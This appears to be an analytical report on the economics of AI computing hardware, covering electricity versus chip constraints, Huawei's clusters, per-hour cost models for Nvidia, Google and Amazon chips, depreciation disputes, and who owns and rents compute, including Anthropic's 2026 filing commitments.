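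Because electricity is cheap compared with chips, developers will pay a lot to avoid waiting for power. If the electricity price doubled to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt site would cost an extra $526 million a year to run. Leaving its finished equipment without power for one month would cost about $670 million in lost equipment value. CSIS gives the example of xAI, which rented mobile gas generators in Memphis instead of waiting for the grid. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought 140 megawatts online there in 122 days.

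It is less clear that power limits the American industry as a whole. CSIS claims hyperscalers can't get enough electricity even for the chips they already have, and that access to advanced chips is a secondary concern. Ostrovsky thinks the US will probably manage to expand the power supply, since operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. Other Epoch AI researchers argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

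CSIS's claim is hard to reconcile with the shortage of chips and memory in late 2026. If the hyperscalers had large numbers of chips that they couldn't switch on, they would presumably be less eager to order more. A lack of power probably delays many individual sites, sometimes for years, while chips limit how fast the industry as a whole can grow.

A developer's computing power is thus the smaller of two quantities:

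- the number of chips it can get × the speed of each chip;
- its electricity supply × the computing power it gets per watt.

Energy efficiency should decide which chips a developer runs only if electricity limits the developer more than chip supply does. A developer with more power than its chips can use should run any chip it can get, as long as the work is worth the cost of the electricity.

### Huawei's clusters

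Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a good test of this, because it is inefficient and the company operates in a country with abundant electricity. It draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's rack of 72 GB200s, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025). It performs 300 petaFLOP per second at 16 bits, compared with about 180 for the Nvidia rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. These figures imply that the Huawei system needs about 2.5 times as much power per FLOP, though Tom's Hardware gives 2.3 and the subtitle of Patel and colleagues' article gives 2.6.

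Huawei's power disadvantage is smaller for serving models, where memory usually matters more than arithmetic. Per unit of memory bandwidth, the Huawei system draws 1.9 times as much power as the Nvidia rack. The disadvantage could be larger for training, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's and its chips are probably idle more of the time. If an Ascend cluster reached 30% utilisation and a GB200 cluster 40%, and both drew full power, the gap would widen from 2.5 times to 3.3 times.

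The inefficiency comes partly from the chips, most of which TSMC made with an older 7-nanometre process, and partly from the 6,912 transceivers in the optical links. Patel and colleagues think accepting this inefficiency is sensible for a company that has plenty of power but only slow chips.

The gap is about the same at a real site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Ascend 910B and 910C chips. It has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, or 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt. With the overheads given above, a GB200 site would get about 1,200, or 2.5 times as many. This evidence is not fully independent, because Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from the chips' efficiency.

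### Does cheap electricity make up for it?

With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the reference run would use about 830 gigawatt-hours on CloudMatrix systems and 330 on GB200s. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $50 million and $20 million. Chinese electricity would have to cost 2.4 cents for the CloudMatrix bill to match the GB200 bill, but anyone who could afford the hardware could also afford the extra $30 million.

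Horinger's running costs lead to the same conclusion. With cooling and electrical losses, the site would draw about 240 megawatts, which would cost about $125 million a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about 2% of the site's capital cost, which Epoch AI puts at $6.4 billion. The capital figure is weak because it works out at about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of the site's growth, so Epoch AI probably calculated it from the power capacity and not from what Huawei paid. Even if the site cost half as much, a year's electricity would be only 4% of its capital cost.

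The quantity of electricity could matter more than the price. A one-gigawatt site could hold CloudMatrix systems equivalent to about 350,000 H100s, or GB200s equivalent to 860,000, so Huawei needs about two and a half times as much power to provide the same computing capacity. China can probably supply it. Patel and colleagues write that since 2011 the country has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. Fortune (2025) quotes Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, who toured the country's AI hubs and found that people there treated energy as a "solved problem". A tour is weak evidence on its own, but this account is consistent with the growth of the grid.

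The main constraint is chip supply. A gigawatt of CloudMatrix systems would take about 440,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than half of the 800,000 Ascend chips of all types that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, and US export controls restrict its access to memory and advanced manufacturing.

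At Horinger's efficiency, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 2.6 gigawatts, including cooling. If they were as efficient as the GB200 but no faster than they are now, they would need only about 1 gigawatt. China would save 1.6 gigawatts, which it could probably spare anyway, but would gain no computing power. Horinger seems to be short of chips. About 24% of the rack space in the surrounding district is empty, based on the occupancy rate Epoch AI uses, though new buildings also take time to fill.

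At Huawei's current scale, abundant electricity compensates for the Ascend's inefficiency because it lets Huawei run every chip it can make, but it can't make up for the chips Huawei is unable to produce. If Huawei matched Nvidia's 2026 output at Horinger's efficiency, the chips would need about 68 gigawatts, more than twice what all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would draw. Efficiency might matter at that scale even in China, but Huawei would first have to produce about 26 times as much computing power as it does now.

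## The full cost of an hour of computing

The purchase price and the electricity bill are only part of what a chip costs its owner, who also pays for servers, networks, financing, a building and staff. All of this together, over the chip's life, is the total cost of ownership. To compare chips, a buyer has to divide a year's share of it by the work the chip does in that year:

cost per useful hour = (capital charge + electricity + building and staff) ÷ (hours in use × relative speed × utilisation)

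A useful hour here is the work an H100 would do in one hour at its full rated speed. At the usual 40% utilisation, an H100 takes two and a half hours to do that work.

### The terms of the formula

The capital charge is the largest cost. It is the equal yearly payment that would repay a loan for the hardware, with interest, over the chip's useful life:

capital charge = hardware price × i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

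Here i is the interest rate and n is the useful life in years. At 8% over five years, hardware that costs $45,000 has a charge of $11,270 a year. An average of $9,000 of that repays the price, and the rest is interest. A company that pays cash has much the same cost, because it could have earned a return on the money elsewhere. The formula sets the hardware's value at zero after n years, so any residual value would lower the charge.

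The hardware price has to include more than the chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* states that its chip prices leave out servers, clusters and buildings.

Hours in use are the 8,760 hours in a year minus the time a chip is broken or idle. A chip in use for half as many hours costs twice as much per useful hour. Relative speed is the chip's peak speed divided by the H100's.

Utilisation also corrects for datasheets that overstate a chip's speed, some more than others. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, report that even in tests designed to maximise speed, Nvidia's Hopper chips reached only about 80% of their rated peak, Blackwell in the 70s and AMD's MI300 series in the 50s and 60s. The chips can't draw enough power to hold the clock speed that the rating assumes. Google had less reason to inflate its figures, since for years it used most TPUs itself. Patel and colleagues give 30% utilisation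 as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia GPUs and think a skilled team might reach 40% on TPUs.

### Three chips compared

The table applies the formula to Nvidia's GB200, Google's TPU v7 (also called Ironwood) and Amazon's Trainium3. It assumes a useful life of five years, 8% interest, 8,000 hours in use, 40% utilisation and electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Speeds are peak rates for 8-bit arithmetic.

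| | Nvidia GB200 | Google TPU v7 | Amazon Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | any large buyer | an outside buyer | Amazon |
| Hardware price per chip, installed | $45,000 | $28,000 | $15,000 |
| Site power at full load | 2.9 kW | 1.7 kW | 1.5 kW |
| Capital charge per year | $11,270 | $7,010 | $3,760 |
| Electricity per year | $1,220 | $720 | $630 |
| Building and staff per year | $3,770 | $2,210 | $1,950 |
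| Total per year | $16,260 | $9,940 | $6,340 |
| Cost per hour in use | $2.03 | $1.24 | $0.79 |
| Relative speed (H100 = 1) | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| **Cost per useful hour** | **$2.03** | **$1.35** | **$1.52** |

For the GB200, the table starts with the $37,500 per GPU in Google's 2024 order and adds an assumed 20% for the rest of the rack and the network. For the TPU, Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic is paying Broadcom about $10 billion for 400,000 chips in finished racks, or $25,000 each. The table adds $3,000 to that for the network between racks.

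Amazon doesn't publish a price for Trainium3, so the price here is a guess. It is the B200's production cost scaled down by memory capacity, with a one-third margin added for the design partner and the total then doubled to account for the server and network. The margin is lower than the 50% assumed earlier for Broadcom because *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that Amazon leaves its partners much less profit than Broadcom makes on other companies' chips. The Trainium3 power figure assumes the same efficiency as the GB200.

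In this calculation, chips draw 80% of full power on average. The building and staff cost $1,300 a year per kilowatt of site power. This corresponds to a building cost of $10 million per megawatt over 15 years, plus a little for staff and repairs.

These results are close to the most detailed public estimates. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts the owner's cost of a GB200 at $1.84 an hour, and the table's total is $1.86 when spread over all 8,760 hours of the year. The cost of a TPU depends on who owns it. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* distinguishes the cost to the company that designed the chip from the cost to its customers, who also pay that company's profit. Google's own cost for a TPU v7 is about $1.03 an hour. The price comparisons in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) imply about $1.21 for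 an outside buyer, compared with $1.13 here. All of these costs are modelled, and nobody outside the companies has seen the invoices.

The TPU would still cost less even if its power figure were much too low. XPU.pub reports that Ironwood needs about as much power as Blackwell. If it needed the full 2.9 kilowatts, it would cost $1.63 per useful hour, 20% less than the GB200.

The Trainium3 result is less certain. Amazon could pay up to about $23,500 per installed chip before Trainium3 cost more per useful hour than the GB200, but only at 8 bits. According to Patel and colleagues, Trainium3 doubles its predecessor's 8-bit speed but leaves the 16-bit speed unchanged, so at 16 bits it runs at about a quarter of its 8-bit speed, while the other two chips run at half of theirs. A useful hour at 16 bits would then cost about $3.05 on Trainium3, 50% more than on the GB200.

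### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the cost per useful hour.

| Change | GB200 | TPU v7 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.03 | $1.35 | $1.52 |
| Useful life of 3 years | $2.81 | $1.87 | $2.02 |
| Useful life of 6 years | $1.84 | $1.22 | $1.40 |
| Interest of 5% | $1.85 | $1.23 | $1.38 |
| Interest of 10% | $2.16 | $1.43 | $1.62 |
| Utilisation of 30% | $2.71 | $1.80 | $2.03 |
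| Utilisation of 50% | $1.63 | $1.08 | $1.22 |
| Electricity at 4 cents | $1.98 | $1.32 | $1.47 |
| Electricity at 12 cents | $2.18 | $1.45 | $1.68 |

Utilisation affects the cost of a useful hour most. On a GB200, raising it from 30% to 50% saves $1.08 per useful hour, compared with $0.97 for the full range of useful lives, $0.31 for interest and $0.20 for electricity. Utilisation can also reverse the ranking of chips, because it depends on the developer's engineers as well as on the hardware. A team that reaches 40% utilisation on a GB200 but less than 27% on a TPU v7 pays less per useful hour with the GB200, even though the TPU costs much less to own.

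The largest single increase, though, comes from assuming that a chip has a useful life of three years. A developer can measure utilisation within weeks of starting a cluster and then work to improve it, but buyers don't know a chip's useful life in advance because it depends on how good and how plentiful chips will be several years later.

### The dispute over useful life

A company that buys chips spreads their price over the years it expects to use them, which accountants call depreciation, instead of subtracting it all from profit in the first year. Spread over six years, $45,000 of hardware reduces profit by $7,500 a year. Over three years, it reduces profit by $15,000 a year. The total expense and the cash spent are the same either way, but the six-year schedule adds $7,500 to reported profit in each of the first three years and subtracts $7,500 in each of the next three. As long as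 the company's hardware purchases keep growing, the gains from newer hardware outweigh the losses from older hardware.

The hyperscalers lengthened these periods in the early 2020s. Alphabet and Microsoft both went from four years to six for their servers. Meta settled on five and a half years in 2025. But Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five that year, citing the pace of AI development.

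Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, attacked these depreciation periods in November 2025. He called understating depreciation "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", as *Tech Investor Michael Burry Alleges Accounting Irregularities at Hyperscalers* reports. He argued that Nvidia's product cycle is two to three years, so companies that buy its products should be shortening the periods, not extending them. He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to The Dig, a newsletter.

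Nvidia replied with a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts. According to a summary by the blogger Dubach, the memo's main point on depreciation is that customers still make heavy use of A100 chips, which Nvidia released in 2020. Burry answered that this confuses use with value. "Just because something is used does not mean it is profitable," he wrote, as quoted by the investment platform Webull. He compared old chips to the old planes that airlines keep for the Thanksgiving rush, which earn very little and are not worth much.

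Burry is right that use alone proves little, but the product cycle he cites is also weak evidence. A new chip makes an old one obsolete only if buying and running the new chip costs less than running the old one. On the assumptions above, a fully paid-for H100 still costs about $2,940 a year in electricity, building and staff, or $0.92 per useful hour. That is less than half the full cost per useful hour of a new GB200, so the arrival of Blackwell was no reason to scrap H100s.

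The comparison with Rubin is closer. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin costs its owner $3.57 an hour. With the same 8,000 hours in use and 40% utilisation, that is about $1.11 per useful hour at 8 bits and $2.44 at 16 bits. An H100 is thus still worth running four years after its release, though only barely for work that suits 8-bit numbers. It also takes up power and space that a Rubin could use to do far more. An owner with power to spare can ignore the cost of the building, which it has to pay anyway, and the H100 then costs only $0.22 per useful hour.

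Cottier and colleagues estimate useful life differently, by assuming that hardware loses about 28% of its remaining value each year, in line with improvements in the price-performance of new chips. This leaves 38% of the value after three years, compared with 50% on a six-year depreciation schedule, 40% on a five-year schedule and nothing on a three-year schedule. Their rate excludes the extra speed from lower-precision numbers, which would make old chips lose value faster, but it also predates the current shortage, which slows that loss. Patel and colleagues give GPU clusters a useful and economic life of four to five years.

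So Burry's criticism is somewhat persuasive against a six-year schedule, but much less so against Amazon's five-year one. A three-year life looks too pessimistic while buyers can't get all the new chips they want. If the shortage ended, chips bought in 2026 could lose value much faster than the A100 did.

### What it costs to rent

A developer that rents chips pays for all of the above plus the cloud company's profit, but doesn't have to estimate how long the chips will stay useful. Using prices from 2015 to 2023, Cottier and colleagues found that training costs calculated from cloud prices were about twice those calculated from the cost of owning the hardware. If that ratio still held, a GB200 would rent for around $3.70 an hour, though prices could easily be higher in a shortage.

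When the hourly rental price is twice the owner's hourly cost, renting is cheaper for anyone who needs the chips less than half the time. Renting suits a university or start-up that runs occasional experiments. A frontier developer keeps its chips busy all year, so it either buys them or negotiates a long contract at a much lower price.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic pays Google $1.60 an hour for each TPU v7 it rents. This is about 55% more than Google's own cost and 32% more than the $1.21 an hour it costs a buyer to own the chip. They call this a favourable price for a flagship customer. They also estimate the whole contract at $42 billion for 600,000 TPUs, or $70,000 per chip, which would pay for five years of continuous use at $1.60 an hour. If the contract does last five years, Anthropic has agreed to pay the full rate even as the chips approach five years old, which suggests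 that neither side expects them to be worthless after three. However, both estimates come from the same analysts, who may have assumed a five-year contract when making them.

Smaller customers have little pricing information. Spheron's *Google TPU v7 Ironwood vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) notes that Google's public pricing page still listed no price for Ironwood more than two months after the chip became generally available in April. Spheron is a vendor with an interest in the comparison, but this claim is easy to check.

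### What the sellers' claims compare

Google says its newest training chip, the TPU 8t, has 2.7 times better price-performance than its previous TPU, not a GPU. NAND Research's *Google Cloud* and daily.dev's *TPU 8t and TPU 8i technical deep dive* (a summary of Google's technical post) both give the baseline as Ironwood. The 80% improvement claimed for the TPU 8i, the serving chip, is also over earlier TPUs, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*.

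Even as a comparison between TPUs, the 2.7 may depend on precision. The 8t's 4-bit peak is 2.7 times the 8-bit peak of Ironwood, which has no 4-bit mode. If the two chips cost the same per hour, the ratio of these peaks would account for the entire claim. The match could be a coincidence, since Google may have measured a real training run on chips with different prices. But if the claim is based on these peaks, a developer who trains at 8 bits should expect closer to 1.4 times.

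Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 Instances Now Generally Available* (2024) states that servers with Trainium2 offer 30% to 40% better price-performance than "the current generation" of its GPU servers, the P5e and P5en. A P5en holds eight H200s, according to CloudPrice's *p5en.48xlarge vs trn2.48xlarge*, so the comparison is with an older generation of GPUs, the one before Blackwell.

Amazon also sets the rental price of both servers, so it could make the claim true by charging more for the H200s, whatever Trainium2 costs to make. At 8 bits, the 16 chips in a Trainium2 server peak at 20.8 petaFLOP per second, about 31% more than eight H200s, so equal rents would produce most of the claimed advantage on paper. AWS's product page, *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers*, still includes the comparison, which is easy to confuse with Trainium3's 30% to 40% gain over Trainium2.

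NAND Research's *AWS Releases Trainium3, Teases Trainium4* repeats another Amazon claim, that a Trainium3 system has up to 4.4 times the computing power of a Trainium2 system. More than half of that increase comes from putting 144 chips in the system instead of 64, and each chip is about twice as fast. The comparison does not account for price.

Nvidia chooses favourable baselines too. A chart from Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave shows Rubin producing ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200. Ibarra and colleagues point out that the GB200 ran software from 2025. Compared with a GB300 on software from July 2026, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt when each user received up to 100 tokens a second, and about four times as many at 200. CoreWeave ran the test on a pre-production rack, and nobody has independently verified the results.

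### What independent tests have measured

The best outside evidence on TPUs comes from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark for serving models. Ibarra and colleagues tested a TPU v7 against Nvidia's B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, using 8-bit numbers on all three. When each user received 100 tokens a second, a million tokens cost about $0.18 on the TPU, $0.22 on the B200 and $0.28 on the B300. At 20 tokens a second, the TPU produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200, so each token cost about a third less. That is close to the gap between the TPU and the GB200 in the table above.

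These results favour the TPU more than an average customer's would. Google chose Qwen3.5 as the first model to optimise, and the work took hundreds of engineering hours. The test measured speed, but the costs come from SemiAnalysis' own cost model. Nvidia's chips were still ahead at 4 bits. GB300 racks also beat the TPU by about 30% per dollar over part of the range when they used separate chips to read prompts and to write answers. The TPU software available to outsiders did not yet fully support this method.

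None of this measures training. MLPerf, the industry's public benchmark for training speed, records time but not cost, so published comparisons of training costs are modelled estimates. Patel and colleagues calculate that Anthropic pays 52% less per unit of useful training arithmetic with rented TPUs than it would with GB300s. But they assume 40% utilisation on the TPUs and 30% on the GPUs. With equal utilisation, the saving falls to 36%. TPU utilisation would have to drop to 19%, with the GPUs still at 30%, to eliminate the saving. The TPU is therefore probably cheaper for a team as skilled as Anthropic's, although the size of the saving is uncertain.

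The case for Trainium in training is weaker. Amazon told Patel and colleagues that Trainium3 achieves 43% utilisation at 16 bits on conventional models with standard PyTorch code, and 20% to 30% on mixture-of-experts models. With hand-written kernels, Amazon claims about 60% and 40%. At the $15,000 assumed above, Trainium3 would need that 60% to match the cost of a GB200 at 40% utilisation. Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, suggest a better reason to buy the chips. They write that Trainium2 lags Nvidia's systems in many ways but offers more memory bandwidth for its total cost, which suits Anthropic's plans for reinforcement learning.

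## Who owns the chips and who uses them

Google owns roughly three times as much computing power as its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users in the world but own almost none of the chips they train on. Several kinds of company can stand between a chip and the developer who uses it, because there are four different ways to hold one:

- Owning a chip means having legal title to it. The owner can sell it or borrow against it, and loses money if its value falls faster than expected.
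- Leasing means paying for the exclusive use of particular machines for a fixed term. The lessee normally pays whether or not it uses them, and the machines then go back to the owner.
- Renting from a cloud means buying computing capacity as a service. The cloud company chooses the machines, repairs them and can usually move a customer to others.
- Physical control belongs to whoever runs the building, and can therefore cut the power or remove the chips.

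Suppose investors set up a company that buys 100,000 chips and leases them to a cloud company. The cloud company installs them in another firm's data centre and rents the capacity to an AI developer. One company then owns the chips, another leases them, a third houses them and a fourth uses them. The developer may never deal with the owner.

A $63 billion deal from October 2026 comes close to this. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports that three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company, which will buy Broadcom's chips and network equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic wants more data centres of its own, under a programme called Anthropic Direct, but partners will find the sites and power and manage the buildings, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). If the Broadcom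 chips go to such a site, the new company will own them, Anthropic will lease them, and a partner will have physical control of them.

### The owners

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that TPUs provided almost 4 million of these, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The other four companies had mostly Nvidia chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad.

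Epoch AI estimates chipmakers' sales, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, press reports and analysts' estimates. When an input is uncertain, Epoch repeats the calculation with many plausible values and reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results.

Errors in the TPU estimate would change the 71% figure only slightly. If Google's TPUs amounted to only 3.1 million H100-equivalents, the five companies' share would fall to about 70%, and at 4.5 million it would rise to about 72%. The split of Nvidia chips between hyperscalers and everyone else matters more. Epoch AI is particularly unsure about that split before 2024, and about Oracle before 2025, so the rise from 63% is less certain than the 71% itself.

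Epoch AI also uses "ownership" informally, to mean the company that controls the computing power. For example, it credits some data centres to xAI although outside investors own part of them. When a developer rents from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts the chips as the cloud company's. The figures cover delivered chips, including some that were still with server assemblers or waiting to be installed. Epoch AI has tracked chip sales up to mid-2026, but as of late November its series on the hyperscalers' share ran only to the end of 2025.

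Most of the remaining chips outside China probably belong to neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of data centres in operation. Even hyperscalers rent from neoclouds. Meta uses the capacity itself, while Microsoft rents some and resells it to its own customers.

### The users

In September 2026 Epoch AI published separate estimates of how much computing power five American developers used for research, training and serving at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives these medians and 90% ranges:

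| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The first two ranges overlap so much that either company could have been ahead. Google DeepMind's range is the widest because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips. About half go to Google Cloud, which serves outside customers but also runs Gemini for businesses, and the rest go to DeepMind and uses such as search and recommendations. Meta's case is similar. Third parties estimate that in mid-2025 it split its chips evenly between frontier AI and ranking posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips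 are at two well-studied sites in Memphis.

Epoch AI (2026) has to infer the others' computing power from electricity or spending. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 gigawatts a year earlier. Epoch AI converts this capacity to H100-equivalents using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and servers, along with assumptions about how many chips of each generation OpenAI had.

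Spending gives a rough check on the result. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025. If its fleet grew at a steady percentage rate from 390,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents over the year, it averaged about 900,000 and cost roughly $2 per H100-equivalent per hour. That is a plausible price for a fleet that still included many Hopper chips.

Anthropic spent less than half as much as OpenAI that year but ended it with an estimated 68% of OpenAI's computing power. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year. Cheaper chips may also be part of the explanation, since Anthropic relied heavily on TPUs and Trainium. The 1.4-gigawatt figure for Anthropic's power capacity warrants some caution because it comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, a competitor.

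The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31% of the roughly 20 million sold by then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that leading developers probably used less than half of the chips in operation. Their share depends on how long installation takes. If it takes three months, 16 million H100-equivalents were running and the five developers used 38% of them; if it takes six, 12 million were running and they used 51%.

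The share is probably growing. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world total triples. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 20% between them and both kept growing at OpenAI's rate, their share after t years would be:

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

This reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 84% after five. The two companies could not then grow much faster than chip production, however much money they had.

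### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 produced the best public record of how a developer without its own chips obtains computing power. The company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of the first-half spending went to serving paying customers, according to a calculation in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use.

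Mediafax's *Anthropic bate recordul pentru cea mai mare listare bursieră din istorie* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing. Revenue was $16.96 billion, so computing cost about $9.8 billion. The article also gives a figure of $5 billion for the quarter, which probably covers only the computing power that Anthropic bought at short notice.

The main contracts are below. The amounts come from the public filing of 26 October, except for Google's minimum, which is the higher figure from an amendment a week later. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) describes the amendment.

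| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount | Until | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | leased TPUs | about $161.2 billion in rent | five years per lease | no, except on default |
| Google | TPU capacity | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | cloud capacity, including Trainium | at least $110 billion | April 2036 | only if Amazon breaks the contract |
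| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPU capacity | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPU capacity | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | only if Microsoft breaks the contract, or for undelivered parts |
| Nscale | Nvidia Rubin capacity | up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | only if Nscale delivers late or breaks the contract |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPU capacity | about $41.3 billion | 2034 | $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda fails to lease a building in time |
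| AMD | MI450 GPUs | expected to exceed $20 billion | not stated | only if AMD breaks the contract |
| Google and others | more TPUs, delivered 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion expected | not stated | not stated |

Anthropic seems to have gained the use of the chips without owning them, since the filing describes leases. In 2025 SemiAnalysis had described the first Broadcom order as a purchase of 400,000 TPUs, and Epoch AI had also expected Anthropic to buy chips.

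### Why the totals differ

Press reports have put Anthropic's commitments at anything from about $500 billion to $900 billion. The figures come from successive filings and count different things:

- $518 billion comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* lists the amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD, and they add up to exactly this total. The first four make up the 80% that Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The Korea Times has the whole sum falling due in a single year, but it covers about a decade.
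- $542 to $567 billion is Forlini's total from the public filing of 26 October. It consists of $417 billion in contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 plus the $125 to $150 billion of later TPUs. She dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which can't be right for all of it, since the Google and Amazon terms listed above begin in April and May 2026.
- $782 to $807 billion is Tom's Hardware's sum of the contracts named in the same filing, which left Anthropic's own total blank. The New York Times and MarketWatch also arrived at up to $807 billion. As IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out, that figure combines firm commitments with potential spending.
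- $895.4 billion is the total that Anthropic itself added on 2 November, for purchase commitments and leases up to 2045. About $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions or on rights to terminate.
- $900.9 billion is the same total in the amendment of 10 November, reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It leaves out another $150 to $175 billion of arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

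The registration took effect on 18 November, the day Anthropic set the share price (Anthropic, 2026). Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), published then, still gives amounts that match the $900.9 billion.

That is the best figure for what Anthropic has agreed to pay, but much of it is unexplained. The contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda total about $644 billion, even counting SpaceXAI and Nscale at their maximum. The rest, more than $250 billion, must come from deals that the filings hardly describe. Some of it may be leases for Anthropic Direct, which Forlini puts at $125.2 billion in rent, though these may overlap with the Broadcom leases.

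Only $70.7 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments falls due in the year to September 2027, but that is almost twice what the company would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that about half of the total, $451.6 billion, falls due before the end of 2030.

### SpaceXAI as owner and landlord

Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the chips it used. Its two Memphis sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX.

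Colossus 1 had about half the computing power xAI was using in total a few months earlier. xAI could rent it to Anthropic because it was expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and because Anthropic agreed to pay a high rent of up to $15 billion a year. For Colossus 1 alone, that would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with about $1.50 if a GB200 rents for $3.70 an hour. The rent also covers part of Colossus 2, but that part would have to supply more than 850,000 H100-equivalents to bring the price down to $1.50, so Anthropic is probably paying a large premium for chips that are already running.

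The SpaceXAI contracts have since grown, from up to $84.5 billion in the September draft to up to $120.5 billion in the October filing. At full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, they will cost about $3.1 billion a month. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing between July and September.

SpaceXAI has given a competitor a lot of computing power in return. But it can also cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so it could take the chips back if it needed them for its own models.

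### OpenAI's move towards ownership

OpenAI rented nearly all of its computing power until the end of 2025, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It signed deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI forecasts internally that its data-centre capacity will be in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

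These figures exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that including them would add about 25%, and at most 50%, to OpenAI's total. OpenAI receives part of the revenue from these chips but has no say in how Microsoft operates them.

OpenAI is trying to get some of its computing power more directly. It has designed a chip with Broadcom for serving models, and it reportedly plans to buy TPUs from Google. There is no public evidence yet that either has replaced much rented capacity. A developer that needs several more gigawatts within a year can't stop renting, because the clouds have already ordered the chips and secured the power.

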